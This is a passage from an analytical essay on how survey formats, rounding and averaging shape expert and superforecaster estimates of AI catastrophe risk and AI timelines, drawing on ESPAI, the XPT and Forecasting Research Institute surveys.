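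Giustinelli and colleagues refined the method by classifying each person's rounding separately for the middle and the ends of the scale, and for different topics. They also generally required at least two detailed answers, instead of one, before treating anyone as precise. In their example, a person answers four questions about personal finances with 5, 30, 60 and 85. The person seems to round to multiples of 5 near the ends and multiples of 10 in the middle, so the researchers interpret the 5 as 2.5% to 7.5% and the 30 as 25% to 35%.

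Under these rules, "5%" can stand for quite different ranges:

| The person's other answers near the ends of the scale | Inferred rounding | What "5%" becomes | As a 1-in-X chance |
|---|---|---|---|
| Numbers such as 3% and 12% | To the nearest 1% | 4.5% to 5.5% | 1 in 22 to 1 in 18 |
| Multiples of five, such as 15% | To the nearest 5% | 2.5% to 7.5% | 1 in 40 to 1 in 13 |
| Only multiples of ten, such as 20% and 90% | To the nearest 10% | 0% to 10% | Anything up to 1 in 10 |

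The last range includes both 1 in 30 million and 1 in 10. An answer of 0% is nearly as ambiguous, because someone who rounds to the nearest 5% would give it for any risk below 2.5%, or 1 in 40.

The ranges describe rounding well, but the method assumes that people round to the nearest number they use. Many people avoid percentages below 1 altogether, as if the scale stopped at 1%, which matters particularly for AI catastrophe. Suppose somebody believes the risk is 1 in a million but writes 1% because they don't want to say zero. If their other answers include numbers like 3% and 12%, the method turns the 1% into a range of 0.5% to 1.5%, and even the bottom of that range is 5,000 times the risk they believe in.

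The method also doesn't show why somebody rounds. Giustinelli and colleagues suggest letting people answer with either a number or a range, which would distinguish a researcher who answers "1% to 15%" from one who answers "4%".

### Better forecasts from the same answers

Correcting for reporting habits can reveal information that the raw percentages hide. Comerford showed this with the English Longitudinal Study of Ageing, which asks people over 50 for the chance that they will live to a certain age. Because the study re-interviews participants every two years, Comerford could check their answers against thousands of deaths and survivals.

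Earlier researchers had concluded from such answers that men are more optimistic about survival than women, and older people more than younger ones. Comerford argued that these groups were estimating the chances of different events. A man is less likely than a woman to live to a given age, and a step of five percentage points represents a different change in belief at different points on the scale. When he allowed for this, the differences in optimism disappeared.

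He also tried two corrections on the same answers. One replaced each percentage with the person's rank from the lowest answer to the highest, and the other let the relationship between answers and deaths follow a curve. Both predicted deaths better than the raw percentages did. The pseudo R-squared, a measure of how well a statistical model fits, rose from under 3% to over 6%, which is still low.

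The success of the ranks is encouraging for surveys about AI. If the numbers are unreliable but their order is roughly right, a survey can still show which researchers are more worried and whether worry is correlated with experience, for example. But as with the visual scales, a correct order is little evidence that the numbers are the right size.

Kleinjans and van Soest found that allowing for rounding, answers of 50% and missing answers did not greatly change the estimated distribution of people's actual beliefs. Their questions were also about ordinary events in the lives of older Americans.

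How often people answer 0% or 100% can vary by country. Comerford found that 24% of Danes over 50 gave themselves a 100% chance of reaching the target age, compared with 8% of Belgians, although life expectancy was slightly lower in Denmark. The share answering 0% ranged from 1.6% in Greece to 9.8% in Poland. ESPAI's respondents come from all over the world, so national differences in how often they answer exactly 0% may partly reflect how people use the scale.

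### What precision is worth

Rounding would do no harm if people's small distinctions were just noise. Friedman, Baker and colleagues (2018) tested this in *The Value of Precision in Probability Assessment*, using 888,328 forecasts by 1,832 people on 380 questions, such as whether North Korea would test a nuclear bomb before a certain date. The forecasts were made between 2011 and 2015 in the Good Judgment Project, the tournament that first identified superforecasters.

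Friedman and colleagues scored each forecast by its squared distance from what happened, a measure known as the Brier score. A forecast of 60% scores 0.16 if the event happens and 0.36 if it doesn't, and lower is better. They then divided the scale into a few equal bins, replaced every forecast with the midpoint of its bin, and scored the forecasts again. With seven bins, for example, everything from 0% to 14% became about 7%. The table shows how much worse the average score became:

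| Forecasters | Seven bins | Three bins | Two bins |
|---|---|---|---|
| Untrained, working alone | 0.5% | 6% | 15% |
| Trained, working in groups | 3% | 18% | 49% |
| Superforecasters | 40% | 236% | 562% |
| Everyone | 2% | 12% | 31% |

A few questions inflate the superforecasters' average losses. On the median question, they lost 10%, 55% and 142%. They still lost far more than anyone else, partly because their original scores were so good that a small added error was proportionally large.

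The gap was widest for forecasts between 0% and 14%. Rounding these to the midpoint made the superforecasters' scores 32% worse on the median question, but made the median score for the whole pool of forecasters half a per cent better. Superforecasters could evidently tell a 1% event from a 7% event, while many other people's distinctions in that range added little or no accuracy. This is some reason to take a difference between 1% and 7% more seriously when it comes from the XPT superforecasters than when it comes from a general sample.

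The forecasting record does not show that anyone can tell 0.1% from 0.001%. Most of the 380 questions concerned events that were reasonably likely, and forecasters answered an average of 76 days before the question closed. Even if every question had been about an independent event with a 0.1% chance, there would have been a 68% chance that none of the events happened. At 0.001%, that chance would have been 99.6%, so the outcomes would usually have been the same in both cases.

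The Brier score could hardly have distinguished a forecast of 0.1% from one of 0.001%. When an event doesn't happen, the first scores 0.000001 and the second scores even closer to zero. The difference is about one millionth, while the superforecasters' average score was 0.093.

### What heaps do to a median

Suppose 101 people answer a survey. Forty-five say 1% or less, 20 say 5%, and 36 say 10% or more. The median is the 51st answer from the bottom, which is 5%. If five people change their answers from 5% to 1%, the median is still 5%, but if six do, it drops to 1% because 51 answers are now at or below 1%. Starting from the original answers, 15 people would have to change from 5% to 10% to raise the median to 10%.

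So a heap makes the median respond too little to changes in opinion, and then too much. Five people can change their minds without moving the median, and then one more can make the risk seem to fall to a fifth of what it was. People in the heap can also change their minds without changing their answers. If all 20 people in the middle went from believing 7% to believing 3%, they might well still write 5%.

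On ESPAI's five-outcome question, for example, Grace and colleagues report that 58% of respondents in 2023 gave extremely bad outcomes at least a 5% chance, and 38% gave them at least 10%. So 20% answered at least 5% but less than 10%, presumably most of them exactly 5%, and the median falls in this group. About 8% of all respondents, or more than 200 people, would have had to move from this group to an answer below 5% to bring the median below 5%.

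The 2022 median was also 5%, but 48% of the 559 respondents gave at least 10%. If about a dozen more people had written 10% instead of 5%, the median would have been 10%, and researchers' estimate of the risk would have appeared to halve by 2023. Instead, the median stayed the same while high answers became less common. ESPAI's repeated 5% is therefore weak evidence that opinion has been stable.

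Confidence intervals don't solve this problem. Researchers often calculate them for a median by bootstrapping, which means drawing many random samples from the answers and seeing how much the median varies. In the example with 101 people, about one sample in seven would have a median of 1% or less, and nearly all the others 5%, so the 95% interval would run from 1% to 5%. With ten times as many people and the same proportions, both ends of the interval would be 5%, even if everyone who answered 5% really believed something between 2.5% and 7.5%.

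Some of the XPT's intervals around the median looked surprisingly narrow. A commenter under the Forecasting Research Institute announcement explained that their width depends only on how concentrated the answers are near the median, however far apart the extreme answers are. Rounding probably increases that concentration. For AI-caused extinction, Grace and colleagues quote an interval of 0.10% to 0.75% around the superforecasters' median of 0.38%, and one of 0.49% to 10% around the AI experts' median of 3%. These intervals measure how much the median might change with different forecasters of the same kind, but they leave out any error that all the forecasters share because of the response format.

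### Means, geometric means and zeros

The arithmetic mean changes whenever any answer does, but the highest answers dominate it. If 90 people say 1% and 10 people with no opinion write 50%, the median is 1%, the geometric mean is about 1.5%, and the arithmetic mean is 5.9%. A few people who write 50% because they don't know can therefore make a group look several times more worried than its typical member.

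The choice of average can make a large difference, as the XPT forecasts show. In *Dispersion in the extinction risk predictions*, Grilo (2024) pooled 163 forecasts of AI-caused extinction by 2100 from superforecasters and experts, and converted each into a risk per year. Converted back to a risk by 2100, the median of these annual risks is 1%, the geometric mean is about 0.4%, and the mean is about 9%.

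The conversion also makes the heaps at round numbers visible again. To within rounding, the median forecast was 1% for AI, 0.1% for nuclear war and 0.005% for natural causes other than disease, so the tournament's participants seem to have used round numbers well below 1% too. The highest forecast for natural causes was 50%. This may be a typing error or a way of saying "who knows?", since somebody who had thought about asteroids and volcanoes is unlikely to have given them an even chance of killing everyone this century.

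Seven of the 163 forecasters, six of them superforecasters, gave AI-caused extinction a probability of exactly zero. Grilo called such forecasts unreasonable, because nobody can be infinitely confident that humanity will survive, but he supposed that the forecasters meant an astronomically low risk. The percentage format didn't require them to write zero, since another forecaster used it to give a probability of about 1 in 100 billion, the lowest nonzero forecast.

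A single zero makes a geometric mean zero, because the calculation multiplies all the answers together. It barely affects an arithmetic mean, and in a median it counts as one more low answer. Grilo left the zeros out of all his averages, which removed some of the most sceptical forecasters and raised the results. If the seven forecasters who answered zero had written 1 in a million instead, the geometric mean would have been about 0.3% rather than 0.4%. With 1 in 100 billion, it would have been under 0.2%.

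## Asking for a probability or for a year

A survey can also set the probability and ask the respondent for a year. "How likely is human-level AI by 2046?" is a fixed-years question, because the survey sets the year and the respondent gives the probability. "By what year will human-level AI be 50% likely?" is a fixed-probabilities question. Someone who thinks there is an even chance of human-level AI by 2046 should answer "50%" to the first and "2046" to the second.

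AI researchers are less consistent as a group. In all three ESPAI rounds with published results, those asked for probabilities gave answers that imply later dates than those asked for years. The comparison is cleaner than the one in FRI's public survey, because AI Impacts assigned respondents to the two forms at random and showed neither group any examples. But it concerns when AI will reach certain milestones, not whether it will cause a catastrophe.

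ESPAI gives each form to half of its respondents, who keep it throughout the survey to avoid confusion. The main milestone is "high-level machine intelligence" (HLMI), meaning machines that outdo human workers at every task. In AI Impacts' *2022 Expert Survey on Progress in AI* (2022), one group read "How many years until you expect", followed by a 10%, a 50% and a 90% probability of HLMI existing. The other group read "How likely is it that HLMI exists", followed by 10, 20 and 40 years. The questions about occupations used the same three probabilities, but 10, 20 and 50 years. The 40 years in the HLMI question was an old mistake, which Grace and colleagues kept so that the rounds would stay comparable.

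*When Will AI Exceed Human Performance?* (Grace, Salvatier and colleagues, 2017) reported the first round, from 2016. It gives the years in the fixed-years questions as 10, 25 and 50, which differ from those in the later rounds. Grace and colleagues called the two forms logically equivalent, but found that respondents didn't treat them that way in any of the prediction questions or in the pilot studies.

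### From three answers to one date

Each respondent supplies three pairs of a year and a probability. Grace and colleagues fit a smooth curve (a gamma distribution) to these pairs, which gives that person's probability for every future year. They then average the probabilities across respondents for each year and find the year in which the average reaches 50%. They give equal weight to asking for a probability and asking for a year because they do not know which is more accurate.

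Poor curve fitting does not seem to explain the gap. *How should we analyse survey forecasts of AI timelines?* (Adamczewski, 2024) found that some of the curves fit badly. A gamma curve has only two adjustable parameters, so it usually can't pass through three points. One respondent gave a 90% chance within 150 years, but the fitted curve put it at 99.98%. When Adamczewski used curves that matched all three points exactly, the averages hardly changed.

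The gap is also visible before anyone fits a curve. These are the median answers from 2023:

| Milestone | People asked for years | People asked for probabilities |
|---|---|---|
| Human-level AI | 10% in 5 years, 50% in 20, 90% in 50 | 10% in 10 years, 30% in 20, 50% in 40 |
| Full automation of labour | 10% in 40 years, 50% in 70, 90% in 100 | 0% in 10 years, 2% in 20, 10% in 50 |

For human-level AI, people asked for probabilities took twice as many years to reach both 10% and 50% as people asked for a year. For full automation of labour, the version of the milestone that covers every occupation, they reached 10% after 50 years instead of 40. The median person asked for probabilities gave none above 10% for this milestone, so any 50% date for that group depends heavily on how the curves are extended beyond the last answer.

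### The gap in each round

| Round | Human-level AI, people asked for years | Human-level AI, people asked for probabilities | Human-level AI, combined | Full automation of labour, combined |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2016 | Shown only as a graph | Shown only as a graph | 2061 | 2138 |
| 2022 | 29 years | 46 years | 2060 | 2164 |
| 2023 | 17 years | 34 years | 2047 | 2116 |

All the entries refer to a 50% chance. The separate figures for 2022 come from *What do ML researchers think about AI in 2022?* (Grace, 2022). For 2016, a regression that adjusted for region, seniority and other characteristics gives a rough estimate of the gap. People asked for years expected human-level AI about 29% sooner than people asked for probabilities, although the result was only just statistically significant (p = 0.04).

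The gap between the two forms affects the level of the forecasts much more than the change between rounds. From 2022 to 2023, the expected wait for human-level AI fell by 12 years in both groups, so comparing answers to the same form across rounds shows that researchers now expect it sooner, whichever form is used. But a reader who wants a date has to choose between 2040 and 2057, or accept an average without knowing whether either form is right.

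Adamczewski recommends giving a range instead of a single date. He pooled the questions about tasks and occupations and took the median probability for each year, which gave a 20% chance by 2048 and an 80% chance by 2103. The middle half of respondents gave probabilities from 1% to 60% for 2048. Some of that spread comes from the question formats, because the pooled data combines people who answered different forms. Adamczewski notes that a purist might call expert opinion unstable rather than divided.

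### How a small difference becomes decades

Suppose that in 2026 a researcher thinks human-level AI has the same chance of arriving in every year that it hasn't arrived yet. If that yearly chance is *h*, the probability that it arrives within *t* years is

1 − (1 − *h*)^*t*

She says the probability will reach 50% in 2046, 20 years away. This makes *h* about 3.4%. To be consistent, she should say 29% when asked about 2036, because 1 − 0.966^10 is about 0.29.

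If she says 10% instead, *h* is only about 1%, and her implied 50% year is 2092. Her answer for 2036 is 19 percentage points lower than it should be, and the date has moved by 46 years. Lower answers move it even more:

| Probability given for 2036 | Implied chance per year | Implied 50% year |
|---|---|---|
| 29% | 3.4% | 2046 |
| 20% | 2.2% | 2057 |
| 10% | 1.0% | 2092 |
| 5% | 0.5% | 2161 |
| 1% | 0.1% | 2716 |

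Lowering the probability from 29% to 20% makes the implied year 11 years later, but lowering it from 5% to 1% makes it more than five centuries later. An answer of 1% implies a year in the 28th century, but someone who types 1% because it's the smallest number they normally use may have no opinion about that century.

The constant yearly chance is a simplification. If the researcher expects little progress before 2036 and a lot after it, 10% for 2036 and 50% for 2046 are consistent. But the assumption is fairly close to how people answered in 2023. Among respondents asked for probabilities, the median for human-level AI within 40 years was 50%. With a constant yearly chance, that implies 16% within 10 years and 29% within 20, while the actual medians were 10% and 30%.

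### Why the dates might differ

Nobody has established the cause, but people may be anchoring on the years in the question. A respondent who sees 10, 20 and 40 years may assume that the researchers expect the milestone somewhere in that range, and give the middle date about even odds. The answers about retail salespeople fit this explanation. The median person asked for probabilities gave a 50% chance that machines could do the job within 20 years, while about 85% of the people asked for years thought the chance would reach 50% by then.

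The idea that the dates shown in the question pull answers towards them doesn't fit the results for full automation of labour. People asked for years put the 50% point 70 years away, beyond the last date shown to people asked for probabilities. If those dates had pulled answers towards them, the people asked for probabilities should have expected full automation sooner than the other group, but they expected it later.

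Another form of anchoring would predict the right direction for both milestones. People asked "how many years until" may count forward from today, while people asked "how likely" may count up from 0%. If both groups stop too soon, the first gives early dates and the second gives low probabilities, which imply late dates. This is speculative because everyone in each group had the same starting point, which a test would have to vary.

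People may also be reluctant to give high probabilities to something as momentous as human-level AI. The fixed-probabilities question makes them name a year for 90%, whereas the fixed-years question lets them keep their answers at or below 50%. But more than a quarter of respondents said there was a 100% chance that machines could replace retail salespeople within 50 years, so they were willing to use the top of the scale for a less dramatic milestone. Reluctance to give high probabilities also can't explain why the two groups' answers already differed at 10%.

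Rounding is a weaker explanation, since it can move a date either way. In the example above, rounding 14% down to 10% moves the 50% year from 2072 to 2092, but rounding 6% up to 10% moves it from 2138 to 2092. Rounding would produce consistently later dates only if people usually rounded down. The median of 0% for full automation within ten years might be an example, if respondents believed there was a small chance but rounded it down to zero.

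Some respondents misread the fixed-years question. In 2023, Grace and colleagues removed 555 answers from 206 people who gave a milestone a lower probability by a later date than by an earlier one, which is impossible. They removed another 117 answers, from 67 people, because the three probabilities added up to 100% and the person had given falling probabilities elsewhere. Those people had apparently divided 100% among the three dates, as if the dates were separate options. Anyone who did this with rising numbers, such as 10%, 30% and 60%, and made no other mistake would have stayed in the data. Their probabilities for the later years would be too low, making their implied dates too late. The 67 people are too few to explain a doubling of the wait, though there is no way to count the others.

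The remaining explanation is that a question asking for a year has no natural place for "never". AI Impacts accepted "never" as a written answer, and in 2023 recorded it as 100 million years. One such entry raises the average enormously, so the averages that Adamczewski reports show how rare these entries were. At most 1% of respondents can have written "never" when asked how long it would be until full automation was 90% likely, and apparently nobody did when asked the same about a 50% chance of human-level AI. Either almost no one thinks these things will never happen, or people who think so are unlikely to write "never" in a box labelled "years".

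### The same two forms in another AI survey

In May 2024, Dreksler, Caviola and colleagues asked 582 AI researchers and 825 American adults when an AI system will have subjective experience, the capacity to perceive and feel (*Subjective Experience in AI Systems*, 2025). Each person received one of the two forms of the question, and everyone could also give the probability that this will never happen.

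The median AI researcher gave "never" a 10% chance, and the mean was 29%. Anyone who puts more than 10% on "never" can't name a year in which the probability reaches 90%. But the fixed-probabilities form required a year and didn't offer "never" as an answer. Researchers who received that form gave 2100 as the median year for 90%, while those asked for a probability gave only 70% for 2100. The public's answers conflicted even more, with a 90% chance by 2075 in one group and a 60% chance by 2100 in the other. Dreksler and colleagues warn that the missing option may have made the named years too early.

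But the two forms did not differ at every point. After fitting a curve to each person's answers, Dreksler and colleagues found no significant difference between the forms in the typical 50% date (p = 0.88). In the near term, the AI researchers who were asked for probabilities gave, if anything, slightly higher ones. They gave 25% by 2034, while the other group's answers, 10% by 2030 and 50% by 2050, imply roughly 18% by then.

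The lack of a "never" option may well explain a gap at the top of the scale, but ESPAI's gap was already present at 10%. Asking for a year also doesn't always seem to produce an earlier forecast. The later survey used different dates (the present, 2034 and 2100) and a stranger milestone, and either difference could have affected the result.

### Which form works better

To find out which form gives better forecasts, researchers need questions that can be answered soon. Zhu, Petrov and colleagues presented such a study, *The Psychometric Properties of Probability and Quantile Forecasts*, for the Forecasting Research Institute at a 2024 conference. They recruited 1,147 people online to forecast quantities such as the dollar-rouble exchange rate on a certain day.

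In the probability format, people divided 100% among ranges of the exchange rate. In the quantile format, they named five exchange rates, called quantiles, that the true rate had a 5%, 25%, 50%, 75% and 95% chance of being at or below. The year by which a milestone is 50% likely to have happened is also a quantile.

| Measure | Probability format | Quantile format |
|---|---|---|
| Correlation between a person's accuracy in the first and fifth surveys | 0.26 | 0.58 |
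| Internal consistency of six questions (0 is poor, 1 is perfect) | 0.06 to 0.56 | 0.54 to 0.76 |
| Variation in accuracy that the three surveys in between could explain | 17% | 66% |

Quantile answers were much better at showing who forecasts well, and Zhu and colleagues recommend them for finding talented forecasters. Some people misunderstood the format, though, and gave five numbers that went down instead of up, or rose and then fell.

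This provides limited support for asking for years. A format can rank forecasters reliably even if it makes all their forecasts too early. The study also scored the two formats by different rules, and simulations by Zhu and colleagues suggest that the rule for probabilities distinguishes less between forecasters when the outcome is unsurprising. Part of the year format's advantage may therefore come from the scoring. The lowest quantile was 5%, so the study provides little evidence about how to ask for a chance of 0.1%.

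ESPAI's milestones could soon provide a more direct test. In 2016, researchers gave 20 of 32 milestones at least an even chance of becoming feasible within ten years, and those ten years ended in 2026. AI Impacts could now check which group's forecasts were closer. But if AI has progressed faster than most researchers expected, the question format that produced earlier dates will look more accurate even if it makes people careless.

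### What carries over to catastrophe

Grace and colleagues conclude from the gap that even the average of many experts' answers may not be an accurate guide, since an apparently unimportant change in a question can move the answers this much. The format evidently affects even people who work with numbers every day. The same caution applies to the catastrophe questions, because the same people answered them.

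But no one has run a comparable test on the catastrophe questions. All three of ESPAI's direct questions begin "What probability do you put on". In its *FAQ*, AI Impacts cites their similar medians as evidence that the result is robust across versions of the question, but respondents give a probability in all of them. XPT forecasters also gave probabilities.

Simply asking for the year in which the chance of catastrophe reaches a given level wouldn't work. Most researchers who forecast human-level AI seem to think it will arrive eventually, so they can give a year for a 50% chance. But on the five-outcome question in 2023, 42% of respondents gave extremely bad outcomes less than a 5% chance in the long run, so they couldn't name a year in which the chance reaches 5%. Someone might put the total risk at 3%, nearly all of it in the decades around the arrival of human-level AI, so their cumulative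 probability would rise to 3% and stay there. If the survey requires a year, they have to invent one, and if they answer "never", their 3% isn't recorded.

FRI's public survey asked for the year of human extinction. If the chance of extinction is assumed to be the same every year, the median answer implies about twice the risk by 2100 that the same people gave as a percentage. The difference is in the same direction as in ESPAI, but the FRI respondents' other answers were too inconsistent for this result to be strong evidence.

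ESPAI's gap doesn't provide a single correction factor to apply to a 5% chance of catastrophe, because the ratio between the two groups' answers depends on the date. In 2023, people asked for a probability gave human-level AI a 30% chance within 20 years, while those asked for a year gave it 50%, a ratio of 1.7. At 40 years, linear interpolation between the second group's answers gives 77%, against 50% for the first group, a ratio of 1.5. At ten years it gives 23% against 10%, a ratio of 2.3. The ratio seems to grow as the probabilities shrink, but there are no data for chances below 1%. A correction in the same direction would raise the experts' estimates, because asking for a probability makes human-level AI look less likely by any given date.

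A better survey might first ask for the probability that AI ever causes human extinction, then ask respondents to suppose that it does and give the year by which it is as likely as not to have happened. Respondents could answer both questions whether their probability was 3% or 1 in a million.

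## Are the expert figures products of the format?

AI researchers name an earlier date for human-level AI when a survey asks for a year than when it asks for a probability, so working with numbers every day doesn't protect people from the effects of a question's form. Some critics suspect that the well-known expert figures for catastrophe are mostly such effects. Their argument goes roughly like this:

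1. The public's median for extinction fell by nearly six orders of magnitude when FRI switched from percentages to the 1-in-X format and added examples of rare events.
2. Experts would react in a similar way.
3. Nothing shows that the percentage is the better of the two answers.
4. So a median of a few per cent says little about what experts believe.

A commenter under the Forecasting Research Institute announcement asked whether the high estimates were "merely an anchoring bias artifact". The commenter often saw people cite a 2% median among AI experts as a reason to take the risk seriously, and wondered whether the same experts would have said 1 in 50,000 if asked differently.

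The blogger titotal, in *Eight reasons that existential risk estimates are so uncertain*, blames anchoring too, and points out that at least one of the public's two answers must be wrong by a huge factor. Even if the right answer were halfway between 2% and 1 in 30 million on a logarithmic scale, at about 1 in 39,000, both answers would be off by a factor of nearly 800.

The computer scientists Narayanan and Kapoor argue in *AI existential risk probabilities are too unreliable to inform policy* that no estimate of the probability of AI-caused extinction, whatever the answer format, has a sound enough basis for governments to act on.

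### A different complaint about ESPAI

Scientific American's *AI Survey Exaggerates Apocalyptic Risks* criticizes the 5% figure on grounds that are easy to confuse with the format argument. Thomas Dietterich, a former president of the Association for the Advancement of Artificial Intelligence, declined to take part after reading the questions. He objected that many took an "AI-doomer" perspective, and that some told respondents to assume machines will one day outperform people at every task. Tim van Erven, a machine learning researcher in Amsterdam, took part but regretted it, because the survey asked about extinction without saying how it would happen. Margaret Mitchell, chief ethics scientist at the AI company Hugging Face, noted that the survey left out conferences on AI and ethics, and suspected that busy senior researchers were less likely to reply. Other critics pointed to AI Impacts'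 funding from groups linked to effective altruism. Katja Grace, who leads the survey, answered that it is important to know whether most AI researchers consider existential risk a concern.

None of these people mentioned percentages or 1-in-X chances. They could be right about everything even if the response format had no effect.

Some of their objections are weaker than they sound. Only one question about extinction, the five-outcome one, told people to assume that the machines will exist, and the direct questions produced medians at least as high without that assumption. In response to the objection about sampling, AI Impacts says that the invitation described the topic only as "the future of AI progress", and that 95% of people who answered any question reached the end of the survey. If the 5% who dropped out had been the least worried people in the survey, and the least worried 5% of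 the rest had skipped the direct question, the median would still have been 5%. But this calculation covers only people who started the survey, and 85% of those invited didn't.

Dietterich also doubted that most respondents were doing a careful risk analysis. If he's right, many of them hadn't worked out a number before they saw the question, which is when the format can most influence the answer.

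### Would experts move as far as the public?

The FRI employee who replied to the commenter expected experts and superforecasters to move less than the public, but the commenter answered that "less" could still be a lot. If the 1-in-X format lowered superforecasters' answers by three orders of magnitude and experts' by four, the superforecasters' 0.38% would become about 1 in 260,000 and the AI experts' 3% about 1 in 330,000. The expected deaths implied by the experts' figure would drop from 240 million to 24,000, and the disagreement between the two groups would almost disappear.

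Those shifts are hypothetical. FRI had not tried the alternative method on experts or superforecasters when Rodriguez and Harris published Karger's interview in September 2024, and as of December 2026 no published study seems to have tested either group in both formats. The evidence on whether experts would respond like the public is therefore indirect.

The best evidence against a large effect is that superforecasters already give very small percentages, so a percentage format clearly doesn't force people to answer 1% or more. In the XPT, their median for AI-caused extinction was 0.0001% by 2030, 0.03% by 2050 and 0.38% by 2100. Narayanan and Kapoor note that the lowest quarter of the superforecasters' answers for 2100 can't be told apart from zero on the tournament's graph. The AI experts' medians for the same dates were 0.02%, 1.1% and 3%. Experts were still giving answers below 1% in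 2026, when the median member of the Forecasting Research Institute panel put the chance of AI killing over a tenth of humanity by 2030 at 0.08% if progress is slow.

This doesn't show that they would give the same answers in another format. The public also answered in percentages and gave a median of only 0.001% for extinction by 2030, yet their median for 2100 fell 600,000-fold in the follow-up. Someone who can write a tiny percentage may still not think to do so for a date that feels far away. The evidence is stronger for the superforecasters, because their median was below 1% even for 2100.

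Superforecasters' fluency with probabilities may not extend to tiny ones. Tetlock, Lu and Mellers explain in *False Dichotomy Alert* that the tournaments that made superforecasters famous used questions about outcomes the organisers judged to be 10% to 90% likely. The organisers deliberately avoided questions that nearly everyone would get right, such as whether a nuclear war would kill more than 100 million people the next day. In 2022, Tetlock and his co-authors wrote that nobody had tested whether the programme's methods produce teams that can handle very rare events. Tetlock ran the research that identified superforecasters, so he had every reason to mention such a test if one existed.

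Experts who already have a view would probably give more consistent answers across formats, but that doesn't quite address the critics' question of whether a format produced the figures in the first place. An expert who has been saying "5%" at conferences for years will write "1 in 20" in the other format because the conversion is easy, even if the 5% originally came from other people's percentages.

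All this makes a 600,000-fold effect among experts look unlikely, but a 10-fold effect quite possible. A 10-fold drop would lower the AI experts' estimate from 3% to 0.3%, slightly below the superforecasters' current estimate.

### Could 5% mean almost nothing?

AI Impacts has replied directly to the format argument. Its simplest point is that a researcher who thinks the probability is 0.0001%, but feels obliged to enter a whole percentage, would choose 0% or 1%, and it is hard to see why that researcher would enter 5%.

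This is convincing about rounding, but people could also reach 5% in other ways. They might drift towards giving each answer option an equal share, or repeat a number that colleagues use. titotal describes another possibility, called "humility bias", with a hypothetical example. Somebody asks Ed, who knows nothing about volcanoes, for the chance of a giant eruption at Yellowstone in the next 50 years. Ed thinks it's unlikely, but he feels that 99% confidence in no eruption would be arrogant, so he says 5%. That is 700 times the scientific estimate of about 1 in 14,000. An AI researcher who is wary of sounding overconfident could do the same.

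AI Impacts also asks what the higher answers would mean if 5% stood for something minuscule. Many respondents wrote 10% or 50%, and it would be odd if those were failed attempts to write tiny numbers too. Grace, Sandkühler and Stewart report that between 38% and 51% of respondents gave at least a 10% chance to outcomes as bad as extinction, depending on the question. If those people meant what they wrote, there is a limit to how far everyone else could pull the median down:

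| Question | Gave at least 10% | Share of the others who must really mean under 1% to bring the median below 1% |
|---|---|---|
| "Extremely bad", as one of five outcomes | 38% | About four fifths |
| AI advances cause extinction or disempowerment | 47% | About nineteen in twenty |
| Loss of control over AI causes it | 51% | Impossible, since the median stays at 10% or more |

The true median would be tiny only if many respondents privately believed in much lower probabilities than they gave. A critic who blames the format therefore has to argue that many of the answers of 10% and above are inflated too. Some surely are, since people write 50% when they have no idea, and Lina Khan apparently offered 15% as the optimistic answer. But this argument requires the format to distort answers across most of the scale, which is a stronger claim than that people are bad with numbers below 1%.

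AI Impacts also notes that researchers have observed the drop of six orders of magnitude only once. That is correct for a drop of that size on a question about extinction, though the magnifier scale produced a thousandfold drop on a question about sextuplets.

Its last argument is that if reflection and a few comparisons with rare events were enough to make someone abandon 5%, researchers who had thought a lot about the subject should have lower numbers, but theirs are similar or somewhat higher. This is only moderately reassuring, because worry makes people think about a subject, and the worried people's high numbers could mask a drop among the rest. Someone who reads a lot about AI risk also sees many more percentages from other people than comparisons with rare events such as lightning strikes.

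### Why a smaller number isn't automatically better

Even if experts' estimates did fall to 1 in 100,000 in the 1-in-X format, that alone would not show that this was their real opinion. When FRI removed the rarest events from the list it showed the public, several respondents chose the lowest remaining probability. If an expert did the same, their answer would depend on FRI's choice of examples, just as the critics say the 5% answer depends on the percentage format.

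The examples are accurate, which may make the answers that follow them seem more trustworthy. But the figure for lightning comes from counting deaths, and is no evidence about whether an AI more capable than any existing one would kill everyone. Someone who lowers their estimate because 2% now looks absurdly high beside lightning has learned something about the scale without learning whether AI is less dangerous than they thought.

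Narayanan and Kapoor explain why there is no equivalent figure for AI. Forecasters usually start from a reference class, a set of similar past events. Car insurers have thousands of earlier accidents to draw on, but there are no earlier encounters with superintelligent machines. For asteroids, scientists can extrapolate from many small impacts to rare large ones and use physics to estimate how big an impact would ruin the world's harvests. For AI, the uncertain parts are future technology and how people will govern it, and there is no accepted way to calculate either.

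An estimate of a small probability can also be unreliable even when it is based on real data. titotal took a study of more than 13,000 terrorist attacks, in which the chance of an attack falls steadily as the number of deaths rises, and extended the trend to the whole human population. This gave a 3-in-a-billion chance of extinction by terrorism in 50 years. titotal advises against taking this estimate seriously. The data cover three orders of magnitude in deaths, the extrapolation extends seven further, and a slight bend in the trend line could make the estimate a thousand times smaller.

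Narayanan and Kapoor nevertheless think the burden of proof is on those who want to restrict AI development. People cite high estimates to justify restrictions, so in their view advocates have to defend those numbers, including against the charge that they are inflated. A reader replied under the essay that if nobody can estimate the risk, Narayanan and Kapoor can't be confident that restrictions are unnecessary or would make things worse. The reader seems right. The burden of proof doesn't make 1 in 30 million a better estimate than 2%, though it may settle what a government should do in the meantime.

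One person could also hold both numbers without contradicting themselves. Suppose an expert is 90% sure that AI could never kill everyone, and thinks that if this is wrong, the risk is 20%. The expert's overall probability is 2%, although their main view is that the risk is practically zero. Asking for a percentage might prompt the expert to calculate the overall probability, while showing them a list of freak accidents might prompt them to report their main view. Nobody has tested this, but if it happens, the percentage is the answer to use in a cost-benefit calculation, because it includes the possibility that the expert's main view is wrong.

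### What accuracy rewards can settle

The usual way to find out which of two forecasters is better is to score them, and the usual way to get honest numbers is to pay for good scores. Both work badly for tiny probabilities. The squared error hardly distinguishes them, and the main alternative is the logarithmic rule, under which the penalty is minus the natural logarithm of the probability given to what actually happened:

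| Forecast | Squared error if nothing happens | Squared error if it happens | Logarithmic penalty if nothing happens | Logarithmic penalty if it happens |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 0.0001 | 0.98 | 0.01 | 4.6 |
| 0.01% | 0.00000001 | 0.9998 | 0.0001 | 9.2 |
| 0% | 0 | 1 | 0 | Infinite |

Suppose each unit of penalty costs a forecaster $1,000. Someone who believes 0.01% but carelessly types 1% loses about 10 cents on average under the squared-error rule, which gives them little reason to be more precise. Under the logarithmic rule, the same mistake costs about $9.50. The opposite mistake, believing 1% and typing 0.01%, still costs 10 cents under the squared-error rule but about $36 under the logarithmic rule.

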